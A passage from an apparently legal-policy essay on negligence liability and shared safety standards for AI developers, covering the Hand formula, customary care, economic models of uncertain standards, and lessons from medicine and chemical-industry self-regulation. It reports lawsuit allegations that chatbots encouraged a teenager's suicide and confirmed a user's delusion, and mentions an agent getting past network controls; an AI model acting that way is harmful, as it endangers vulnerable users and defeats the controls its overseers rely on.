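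But few AI precautions are as easy to justify as a cheap radio. Monitoring on OpenAI's scale is expensive, and nobody can say as confidently as the tug masters did that a particular test would have prevented a particular attack. A court might well hold that a developer should have copied a rival's inexpensive filter but had no duty to copy the rival's most expensive safeguards.

### Whether developers are more like doctors

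In medicine and law, professional custom has traditionally set the standard of care itself. A doctor who follows an established practice is not negligent, even if a jury thinks a safer practice was available. A doctor may also follow a minority school of thought that other schools strongly oppose. Choi explains that courts defer to actual practice in these fields because practitioners disagree about what good practice is.

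Choi thinks that this approach, called customary care, may suit AI better than ordinary reasonableness, which works poorly when experts are deeply divided. AI practices change quickly, and care that suits a driverless car may not suit a language model. Experts would have to state the industry's custom in court, where outsiders could examine it, so he does not regard customary care as self-regulation. Courts could still condemn practices so bad that jurors need no expert to recognise them. To help identify these, Choi would like a list of the worst practices in AI development, like those the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to compile for cybersecurity. Developers that cannot agree on how long to test a model might still agree that releasing it untested is indefensible.

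The value of a shared standard would depend heavily on which legal model courts used. Under customary care, a developer that followed the standard would have something close to a full defence. But a rival that rejected the standard could be just as well protected in court if it belonged to a respectable minority. Meta could defend its test of whether an AI model *uniquely* enables a catastrophe as one school of thought, and OpenAI could defend its capability levels as another. Customary care would therefore reduce legal risk for careful and less careful companies alike, and put less pressure on the less careful ones to improve.

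The medical model also seems a poor fit for such a small and competitive industry. Medical custom develops among thousands of practitioners, most of whom gain nothing by treating patients sooner than a rival, whereas a handful of frontier developers compete to release first. If they all cut testing to one week, that would become the custom, and under the medical model it would count as due care. Patients have also usually chosen their doctor, but those in the hospital case never dealt with the developer. Courts will probably start from the default of ordinary reasonable care and would need a good reason to make an exception for AI.

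Even under the ordinary rule, custom can sometimes settle a question of care. Hand accepted this fifteen years after the tug case, in United States v. Carroll Towing, the decision that gave negligence law its best-known formula.

### The Hand formula and a delayed release

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand considered the loss of a barge in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster had adjusted the mooring lines on a row of barges, and soon afterwards six drifted loose. One, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller, took on water and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. If his absence was careless, the barge's owner would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

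Hand reviewed a century of cases about unattended boats and found no general rule. He concluded that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the boat will break away, the injury *L* if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

*P* rises in a storm or a crowded harbour. With barges constantly moving in and out during the war, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in daylight. He left open whether one had to stay overnight, and suggested that if the harbour's custom was to leave barges unattended at night, custom should decide the question. Yet he cited an 1843 decision in which a judge held a schooner's owners liable for leaving it unattended in Provincetown Harbor, although that was the custom there. Custom seems to carry more weight on routine matters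 than when the danger is obvious. Jurors might similarly defer to an AI standard on the format of an incident report, but not on whether to release a model that had failed its tests.

Invented figures show how Hand's formula would apply to a delayed release. Suppose that four more weeks of testing would cost the developer $40 million in lost profit and staff time (*B*), and that a successful attack using the model would cause $10 billion of damage (*L*). *P* is the probability that releasing the model now will lead to an attack that the extra testing would have prevented.

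| *P* | *P* × *L* | *B* | Does reasonable care require the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |
| 0.4% | $40 million | $40 million | Break-even |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $40 million | No |

The families' expert puts *P* at 1% and the developer's expert puts it at 0.1%. Nobody has released this model before, so there is no record of past attacks to help decide between the two estimates. The whole case now depends on a tenfold difference, which is not large for a risk of this kind.

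Choosing a figure between the two estimates does not help jurors much, because the verdict depends on how they choose it. If they think the estimates equally likely to be right and take the average, 0.55%, the expected loss is $55 million and the developer should have waited. If they instead choose the figure that is as many times larger than the lower estimate as it is smaller than the higher one, about 0.32%, the expected loss is about $32 million and the developer was entitled to release. Averaging is the correct way to calculate an expected loss here, but few jurors would know that.

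Uncertainty about *P*, the probability of harm, matters most for expensive precautions. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can choose between three safety programmes to reduce a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million but reduces the expected loss by $800 million, so the Hand formula requires it. If all the risks were ten times smaller, that step would save only $80 million and would no longer be required, though the two cheaper steps would still be worth taking. A shared standard could therefore prescribe cheap precautions with some confidence, but the costly ones would remain open to dispute.

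*B* is also uncertain. Ramakrishnan argues that one advantage of negligence over strict liability is that it lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that can break into computers can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. If the four-week delay would deprive defenders of help worth $70 million, the total burden in the invented example rises to $110 million. Reasonable care would then not require the delay, even if the families' expert was right about *P*.

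Jurors rarely do calculations like these, and Ramakrishnan expects them to get broad instructions without fine economic distinctions. The formula is more useful for organising the arguments that experts and lawyers put to them. A rule requiring thirty days of outside testing would replace much of this argument with a simpler factual question, because the drafters would already have judged that a month's testing is worth its cost. They would also have made that judgment before the accident, whereas a jury that knows about two deaths may overestimate how likely they were. But the drafters would work for companies that pay for testing and bear only part of the harm from an attack, so a jury would have good reason to check their estimate.

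### When reasonable care means not releasing

All the precautions so far assume that the developer will eventually release the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts cannot question this assumption in a negligence case, because they ask only whether a defendant took adequate precautions during an activity, not whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, the developer has not failed to take any reasonable precaution and so is not negligent.

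Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a developer may be careless precisely because it releases a model that it knows might behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid, a British judge, who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

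Courts sometimes refuse to ask whether an activity was worth its risk. Few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver liable for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, although every extra mile adds a little danger. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms that permit ordinary driving, and he thinks no such norms permit the release of an AI system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour. If he is right, a developer could complete every test in a shared standard and still be negligent for releasing the model despite the results. The standard would have to specify which results rule out a release, and existing frameworks are least definite on this question.

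Ramakrishnan does not want developers to be liable for every misuse of their models. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's digital wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. He suggests that judges may often need to dismiss weak misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. A shared standard might help judges rule on breach, since they could quickly see whether the developer had taken the usual precautions.

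But Ramakrishnan rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. Suppose a model gives a suicidal user information about methods, and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected the user's distress. He thinks a claim against the developer should not be barred in advance, and notes that several developers now have this kind of monitoring. In Hand's terms, some companies have thought the device necessary, and a jury may conclude that the others were too slack.

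### A company's own framework as evidence

Even without an industry standard, a plaintiff can use the defendant's own safety framework as evidence. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had promised in its framework to have outsiders attack its filters before every release, then skipped this step to meet a launch date. The families' lawyer could use the promise to help prove that the company foresaw attacks on the filters, considered outside testing practicable, and knew it was omitting a precaution it had chosen.

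The promise would not settle the case. The jury compares a company with a reasonable developer, so the company cannot change what the law requires by promising more. If promises did raise the legal standard, the most cautious developer would face the strictest one and would have a reason to promise less. The families would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have used outside testers, and that the testers would probably have found the weakness. A trivial breach, such as Anthropic's three-day delay with a round of evaluations, would not help their case, because it would be hard to connect any injury to it.

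Evidence that a company knew about a danger can also increase the damages. Ramakrishnan notes that if a developer released a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk that it would malfunction, a court might award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. If a framework requires developers to keep test records, those records make such knowledge easier to prove.

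Developers also publish documents about how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These could become important if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's malfunction. One definition of malfunction he considers is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A plaintiff could then compare a transcript with the published document and argue that the difference was itself evidence of negligence. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

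Ramakrishnan worries mainly that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, when the public depends on them for most of what it knows about those risks. Lawyers have the same reason to weaken a client's promises as to discourage written records, and will suggest changing "will" to "may" in the framework. As with records, a shared standard would reduce the temptation, because a company would have to leave the agreement to make a vaguer promise.

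### What plaintiffs allege and what judges have decided

Current lawsuits contain many allegations of careless release but have produced very few findings. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, went further than most before it settled. The judge who let it proceed did not decide whether the defendants were at fault, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as early evidence that plaintiffs in cases of egregious chatbot behaviour will be able to get their claims before a jury. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the suit and four related cases.

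*Raine v. OpenAI* has more to do with the decision to release. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Like Florida's suit, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cut short the planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to launch before Google. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test the model by attacking it. The estate measures OpenAI's conduct against the testing that OpenAI had planned, which resembles using a company's framework against it.

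Several later suits against OpenAI make the same allegation about testing. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, concerns a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If a court accepted this theory, a partner that reviewed a release could be liable along with the developer. The same reasoning might apply to outside organisations that had the power to approve releases under a shared standard.

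Plaintiffs have a financial reason to describe what happened inside the company in such detail. Ramakrishnan explains that punitive damages depend on how badly the judge and jury think the defendant behaved, and that in practice awards for pain and suffering do too. An account of a chief executive overruling his safety staff therefore raises damages more than proof that a test was a few days too short. A 2025 California law also bars defendants from arguing that they escape liability because the AI acted autonomously.

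In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, which reached a federal court in New York in January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued over sexualised images of her that xAI's chatbot Grok had allegedly produced. Because courts restrict claims for emotional distress, proving that xAI's safeguards were careless may not be enough to win. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have to take care not to release a model that does things that would be unlawful if a person did them. Until courts accept something like this, negligence law would give little support to a shared standard on fake sexual images, even if developers wrote the standard clearly.

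Ramakrishnan's list of the first suits, which extends into 2026, includes a judge's ruling only for *Garcia* and cites only complaints for the others. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, the question of duty is still unresolved. So far, developers can learn from these cases what plaintiffs will accuse them of, but not what precautions would have been enough.

Many of the complaints also claim that the chatbot was a defective product, and a shared standard would be less useful against that claim. The jury in a negligence claim examines what the company did, including how long it tested the model and who approved the release, while the jury in a product claim examines the chatbot itself. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers would expect. A chatbot that urges a child to kill himself is defective under that test, however long the company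 spent testing it. Another test weighs the risks and benefits of the design and is much closer to negligence. The judge in *Garcia* let product claims proceed alongside the negligence claim, at least where they concerned the app's design. A developer in a similar case could prove that it had followed every step of an agreed testing procedure, win on negligence and still lose on the product claim.

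## How legal uncertainty changes what developers spend on safety

Courts have issued so few rulings that a developer deciding how much to spend on precautions has to guess what a court will think of them. Andrew Freedman, chief strategic officer at Fathom, warned at an event covered by MeriTalk that a jury might have to judge those precautions ten years later. A company that doesn't know what the law requires may spend too much on care as well as too little. For that reason, economists who have modelled the problem are less sure that reducing the uncertainty would increase care than supporters of a shared standard, who tend to assume it would.

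### Care, harm and the chance of liability

The usual model comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper that preceded their better-known article of 1986, "Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards". They wrote it in terms of harmful activity, but it is easier to follow in terms of care. A company spends *x* on care. The expected harm to other people, *h*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. The chance that a court will find the company liable, *q*(*x*), also falls as *x* rises. The company chooses the *x* that minimises

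*x* + *q*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

Society would prefer the level of spending *x*₀ that minimises *x* + *h*(*x*). Courts arrive at the same level if they apply the Hand formula correctly to each extra precaution. If the legal standard is perfectly clear and equal to *x*₀, the company spends exactly that much, because it would have to pay for all the harm if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

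An unclear standard gives a company one reason to spend too little on safety and another to spend too much. Suppose an extra $1 million of care would prevent $2 million of harm, but the company thinks it has only a 40% chance of having to pay for that harm. Preventing the harm is then worth only $800,000 to the company, so it doesn't buy the precaution. But extra care also makes a court less likely to find the company liable, which may save it from paying for harm that the care didn't prevent. The company may then spend too much, because it gains from this saving while society doesn't: the victims bear the harm instead.

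At *x*₀, the company has an incentive to spend more than it should if

−*q*′(*x*₀)*h*(*x*₀) > 1 − *q*(*x*₀),

where *q*′ is the change in the chance of liability for each extra unit of spending. The left side is what the company saves through better odds in court. The right side is the share of the harm that it expects other people to bear.

When the standard is slightly blurred, a little more spending can greatly reduce a company's chance of being held liable, so the company spends somewhat more than the standard requires. When enforcement is weak, that chance is low whatever the company does, so it has little reason to reduce it further. Calfee and Craswell show that courts' mistakes need not cancel out, even if courts are as likely to ask for too much care as too little. They find underspending most likely when the best level of care would remove nearly all the risk, because little harm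 then remains for the company to avoid paying for. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concludes that companies usually overspend unless courts' views of reasonable care vary a great deal.

### Three levels of care

In an invented example, a developer chooses between three levels of care. All figures are in millions of dollars. In the last three rows, the developer's cost is its spending on care plus the expected harm multiplied by its chance of liability.

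| | Low care | Middle care | High care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 10 | 30 | 60 | |
| Expected harm | 100 | 40 | 30 | |
| Total cost to society | 110 | 70 | 90 | Middle care is best |
| Developer's cost: clear standard at middle care | 110 | 30 | 60 | It chooses middle care |
| Developer's cost: strict, blurred standard (chances of liability 1, 0.9 and 0.05) | 110 | 66 | 61.5 | It chooses high care |
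| Developer's cost: weak enforcement (chances 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1) | 30 | 36 | 63 | It chooses low care |

Under the strict, blurred standard, for instance, middle care costs the developer 30 plus 90% of 40, or 66. High care costs twice as much to provide, but its total cost is lower because it nearly eliminates the risk of liability.

This is an extreme case, since a developer that takes exactly the right care is still held liable nine times out of ten. If the chance of liability at middle care were below about 79%, the developer would stay there. But the example only lets the developer move between widely spaced levels of care, when in practice it could add a few days of testing. If it could also take slightly more than middle care, at a cost of 36 and with expected harm of 38, a smaller chance of liability could change its choice. With a 50% chance of liability at middle care and 20% at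 the new level, its expected total cost is 50 at middle care and 43.6 at the new level. It therefore chooses the extra care, although society would be better off without it.

That mistake costs society only 4, raising the total from 70 to 74. The jump to high care costs society 20, and the fall to low care under weak enforcement costs it 40. In this example, weak enforcement does much more harm than a little vagueness. It can also be remedied without a clearer standard. If courts doubled the damages, the developer's costs in the last row would become 50, 42 and 66, and it would choose middle care.

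### Liability for preventable harm only

The argument that vagueness leads to too much care depends on what a careless company has to pay for. In Calfee and Craswell's main version, the company pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Schwartz recounts Grady and Kahan's objection that a negligent defendant should owe only for the harm that proper care would have prevented.

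Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly requires eleven. An owner who builds a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high. Since ten feet is the best height, those injuries must cost less than the extra foot of fence, so he builds ten feet and pays the damages. On this view, courts that require too much care don't cause anyone to take too much, although courts that require too little still cause people to take too little.

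The same rule would remove the excess care in the table. Under the strict, blurred standard, a developer at middle care would usually owe only the 10 that high care would have saved. Its cost would fall from 66 to about 40, well below the 60 it would spend on high care.

Schwartz finds the objection persuasive in principle but doubts that courts can always apply it. A court can easily tell whether a ball would have cleared a higher fence, but it is much harder to tell whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if the driver had been going ten miles an hour slower. He thinks courts often ignore this question and make the careless driver pay for all the harm.

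AI cases will probably resemble the car example more than the fence example. In the hospital case, nobody can say with confidence which attacks another two weeks of testing would have stopped. If a jury gives the families the benefit of the doubt, the developer will pay for harm it may not have been able to prevent, which encourages excessive care. If a jury insists on proof, the families will often receive nothing, which encourages too little care. Until courts have decided more of these cases, it is hard to know whether the present uncertainty leads developers to take too much care or too little.

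Some precautions are also all-or-nothing. For example, a developer either gives outsiders a version of the model without safeguards or it doesn't. Schwartz describes a separate group of models for such choices, in which a company either obeys the law or breaks it. In these models, courts weaken the incentive to obey whether they let careless companies off or punish careful ones, so uncertainty always reduces compliance. These models give more support to a shared standard. When Schwartz wrote, there was no evidence to settle the matter, either on how often courts make such errors or on how potential defendants respond to them.

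### Which doubts a standard could reduce

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about what the law is, how it applies to the facts, and what the facts are. In the hospital case, whether reasonable care includes outside testing is a question of law. Whether a team from the developer's parent company counts as "outside" is a question of how the law applies, and whether the stranger would have got past a better filter is a question of fact. Muchmore thinks legal uncertainty is less of a problem than people usually suppose, because the other two kinds are so common.

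A shared standard could settle much of what care requires and, with good definitions, many questions about how to apply it. Dated versions of the standard could ease Freedman's worry about hindsight.

A shared standard could do little about the difficulty of proving causation. Suppose the chances of liability in the weak-enforcement row are low because victims can rarely prove what caused their injuries. A clear standard at middle care would free a developer that met it from its remaining liability, reducing the cost of middle care from 36 to 30. Low care would still cost 30, so the developer would have no financial reason to prefer one to the other.

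A shared standard could not help a developer predict how much harm an accident will do or how much a jury will award for it. It also could not settle which state's law applies. An attack on a national hospital group might lead to suits in several states, whose courts could give the standard different weight or disagree about whether the developer owed any duty.

Doubt about whether the precautions work is even more serious, because a standard could make the consequences worse. Suppose developers agree on middle care, but the tests it requires turn out to be useless and expected harm stays at 100. Each developer that complies spends 30 and avoids liability. Society's total cost is 130, compared with 110 if they had all taken low care. If developers had made their own guesses, some might have found a test that worked.

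### Why companies want clarity anyway

Companies can benefit from clear law even if it does not make them more careful. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a company facing more uncertainty may slightly raise or lower its compliance, but that it gains little by doing so and loses much more from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they explain that legal and factual uncertainty harms companies when worse violations are more likely to attract enforcement. They therefore find it unsurprising that large corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

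The invented developer would do the same. Under the strict, blurred standard, its best option costs 61.5, slightly more than the 60 it would cost to meet a clear standard that demanded high care. Under weak enforcement, its best option costs 30, and a clear standard at middle care would save it nothing. A developer that asks for clarity probably feels exposed to lawsuits, but its request is weak evidence that clarity would improve its behaviour.

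*Probabilistic Compliance* reaches the more encouraging conclusion that lower uncertainty tends to leave companies better off and lead them to take more compliant positions. It also concludes that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can resist this by clarifying the law or repeating that it is still ambiguous. If that is right, a developer's lawyers will gradually find the least demanding defensible reading of "reasonable care", and a written standard would leave them less room to do so.

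### When detailed rules are worth writing

In legal theory, a "rule" is a precise command, such as a speed limit, and a "standard" is a general test that courts apply after the event, such as whether someone drove reasonably. The terms are confusing here because a useful shared standard for AI would consist largely of what theorists call rules.

In his 1992 article "Rules Versus Standards", the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and general tests. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right level of care before anyone acts, but a general test costs more to use, because every company has to pay for advice about what it means and every court has to work out the answer afresh. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form. They have another advantage if general tests are so hard to interpret that companies act without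 finding out what the law requires.

Suppose developers spend $12 million working out a detailed rule for outside testing, and it saves $1 million in advice and argument at each major release. The rule pays for itself after twelve releases. If it goes out of date every year and covers only six releases in that time, it never recovers its cost. Precise rules are therefore easier to justify for procedures that come up with every model than for tests of a capability that no model has yet shown.

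Besides saving on lawyers, the same rule could make a catastrophe less likely. If it reduced the chance of a $20 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $20 million even if developers used it only once. This assumes that the drafters know which precaution would reduce the risk, and for new capabilities they often won't know.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue for liability by pointing out that prescriptive rules require policymakers to identify good precautions early, while best practices in AI are still developing. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which are often best placed to find cost-effective ones, and courts judge that choice later with more facts. Developers that wrote their own rules would have better information than a legislature, but they would also have more reason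 to leave out expensive precautions.

### Effort above the minimum

A clear standard gives developers a reason to meet the minimum but removes a reason to exceed it. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows that when companies know exactly where liability ends, they all take the same care, even if their precaution costs are very different. This is wasteful because a company that can take precautions cheaply should take more of them.

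Suppose one developer has better tools and can provide high care for 38 instead of 60. High care by that developer is then best for society, with a total cost of 68 against 70 for middle care. Under a clear standard set at middle care, the developer still chooses middle care, which costs it 30 rather than 38. If a court instead has a 30% chance of condemning middle care and a 5% chance of condemning high care, the developer's expected cost is 42 for middle care and 39.5 for high care, so it chooses high care. An ordinary developer, whose expected cost for high care would be 61.5, stays at middle care. With this small amount of legal uncertainty, each developer chooses the level of care that is best for society given its costs.

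Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also argue that people judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. Someone who finds it easy to take care will assume that others do too, and will expect the law to require more care. This effect is probably weaker among frontier developers than among motorists, because there are few frontier developers and they watch each other closely.

A shared standard may preserve some of this useful doubt, depending on how much protection it gives. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, as it ordinarily is, a developer that meets the minimum still runs some risk and has a reason to do more when it can do so at little expense. A complete safe harbour removes that risk. If the safe harbour starts at low care, the developer in the example pays 10 for low care and 30 or 60 for the higher levels, so it chooses low care. Society's total cost is then 110,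 compared with 90 under the strict, blurred standard, which led to high care. The safe harbour does worse, despite being perfectly clear, because it protects too low a level of care.

Weil and Arnold object to proposals that would give AI companies legal protection in return for transparency and outside verification. They think such protection would greatly reduce the incentive to take any precaution that the law did not expressly require. The incentive would fall most for new dangers, because a developer that discovered one after the standard was written would already be protected and would gain nothing in court by spending money to deal with it.

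One psychological argument against minimum requirements is that they crowd out goodwill. In some laboratory experiments, people did less for someone who imposed a minimum on them than for someone who left them free to choose. The effect was small in one replication and disappeared in another experiment when an agreed minimum bound both sides. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*, which used data from nearly 3,000 households, found little evidence of the effect in real labour markets. None of this research concerns companies deciding whether to release a product, so the financial incentive to stop at the minimum seems a better reason for concern.

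### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. He modelled individuals but expects many of his conclusions to hold for companies. A judgment-proof AI developer may therefore test too little before a release and may release models it should have kept back.

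A clear standard does not solve this problem. Suppose the invented developer can pay so little that its expected payment under low care is 15 instead of 100. Low care then costs it 25 in all. Middle care costs 30, even with the complete protection it brings under a clear standard, so the developer has a financial reason to choose low care despite knowing exactly what the law requires.

The company would take middle care if it were slightly richer. Middle care costs 20 more than low care, so any expected payment above 20 would make the company comply, even though the expected harm is 100. Negligence law can influence a company that could pay for only a fraction of the damage, because taking reasonable care frees it from all liability.

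For catastrophes, though, even that fraction can be a large sum. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, a developer can spend $50 million on an advanced safety programme that leaves a 0.5% risk, or $200 million on a comprehensive one that leaves 0.1%. Suppose a clear standard requires the comprehensive programme and the developer has $10 billion to lose. If it buys only the advanced programme, its expected liability is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, so its total cost is $100 million, half the cost of complying. The comprehensive programme is cheaper only for a developer with more than $30 billion to lose, or $60 billion if a court would find it liable only half the time.

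The largest technology companies have that much to lose, but a small developer that publishes a powerful model's weights may not. A shared standard backed only by the threat of damages would therefore have the least effect on some of the developers that rivals most want restrained.

Companies like this have little reason to buy enough insurance to fill the gap. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who considers buying $100,000 of liability cover. Seven-tenths of the premium would go towards $70,000 of liability that he could never have paid anyway, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. If he does buy it, he will have less reason to do the risky activity too often, but he may become less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions he takes. A shared standard could make precautions easier to monitor, since an insurer can check whether a developer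 gave outsiders thirty days with a model more easily than it can judge whether the developer was careful.

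## Evidence from medicine, chemicals, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Economic models do not settle whether a clearer standard would make AI developers more careful, but other fields have tried similar standards, and researchers have studied some of the results. The evidence varies widely in quality. Economists have compared doctors and chemical plants that came under a new standard with others that did not. The case for the nuclear industry's scheme depends mainly on one scholar's account and insiders' testimony, and there is hardly any evidence on Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour.

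### Doctors and national standards

Many American states used to judge a doctor by what other doctors nearby did. Under this "locality rule", patients who sued also had to find a local physician to testify about local practice, and few physicians wanted to testify against their colleagues. Many states later adopted a national standard, which judged doctors by what doctors across the country did. Because states made this change at different times, Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, could compare doctors' behaviour before and after it, using other states as a control group.

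Frakes estimated that the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30% to 50%. For instance, if a state's surgeons had performed an operation 20% more often than the national average, the excess would fall to between 10% and 14%. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found similar convergence in county surgery records, especially in rural counties. The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on the same kind of legal change.

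The new rule may also have affected doctors by making lawsuits easier. Patients could now bring in an expert from anywhere, so doctors had more reason to fear a claim, whatever the standard required. But the content of the standard better explains why treatment rates moved towards the national average, because a general fear of lawsuits would probably have pushed rates in the same direction everywhere.

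Frakes found no change in patients' health as practice converged, perhaps because the national average was no better for them than local habit. Frakes and Jena (2015) measured the quality of treatment directly and estimated that existing liability rules improve it only modestly. They suggested this may be because the rules hold doctors to the customs of their own profession, and that changing the standard might have more effect.

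These studies support the claim that people change their conduct when legal requirements change. Whether anyone becomes safer depends on what the standard requires. Convergence on a national norm can also reduce care where local doctors had been doing more than the norm required.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Harvard's anaesthetists wrote a list of precautions, whereas the national standards that Frakes studied were legal rules about custom. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) describes the list as specific, detailed and mandatory at nine teaching hospitals. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation. Staff had to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, watch the heart's rhythm continuously, and use devices that would detect low oxygen or a disconnected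 breathing tube.

The motive for the rules was partly financial. In *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, an article for the anaesthesia patient safety foundation APSF, John Eichhorn (2020) recalls that anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty in the early 1980s but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. The hospitals insured themselves, and Eichhorn and his colleagues began work after the insurance body asked whether major accidents were preventable. The department expected resistance but met none, and judged that any hospital could afford the rules. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986. Eichhorn calls them the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for daily practice in modern health care.

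Harvard's accident record looks encouraging, but the improvement could be due to chance. According to a federal evidence review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, Eichhorn found 11 major accidents attributable solely to anaesthesia in over a million cases between 1976 and 1988. Eight were preventable, and only one of those happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985. But about three-quarters of the period came before then. If the standards had made no difference and operations were spread evenly over the period, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of at most one preventable accident afterwards.

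Experts also dispute how much safer anaesthesia became nationally. The Institute of Medicine wrote in 1999 that the death rate had fallen from two in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse replied in 2002 that his data showed about one death in 13,000, and that earlier studies had defined such deaths too differently to establish such a large fall. Insurance costs did fall. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice cover, after inflation, than twenty years earlier. However, premiums across American medicine were unusually high in the mid-1980s, which makes the fall look larger.

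New equipment may explain some of the improvement. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, spread through operating theatres in the same years. In a Danish trial published in 1993, researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without one. Staff using the devices detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but complications and deaths did not measurably fall. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent major accidents. At Harvard's rate of 11 major accidents per million cases, researchers would expect less than a quarter of one accident among that many patients.

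The Harvard standards probably prevented some injuries, because all eight preventable accidents involved a failure to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, which the required devices detect. AI developers may find similar precautions for failures they understand well, such as an agent that gets past its network controls. But a filter against misuse is harder to standardise than a breathing alarm, because people will look for ways round the filter.

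### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry wrote its standard to repair its reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and much of the American public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contain over a hundred management practices.

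The codes specified activities but not results. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but each chose its own target. In principle, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

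King and Lenox had unusually good data because American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants.

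Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, even compared with companies in the same line of business. They then improved their relative performance more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

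The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

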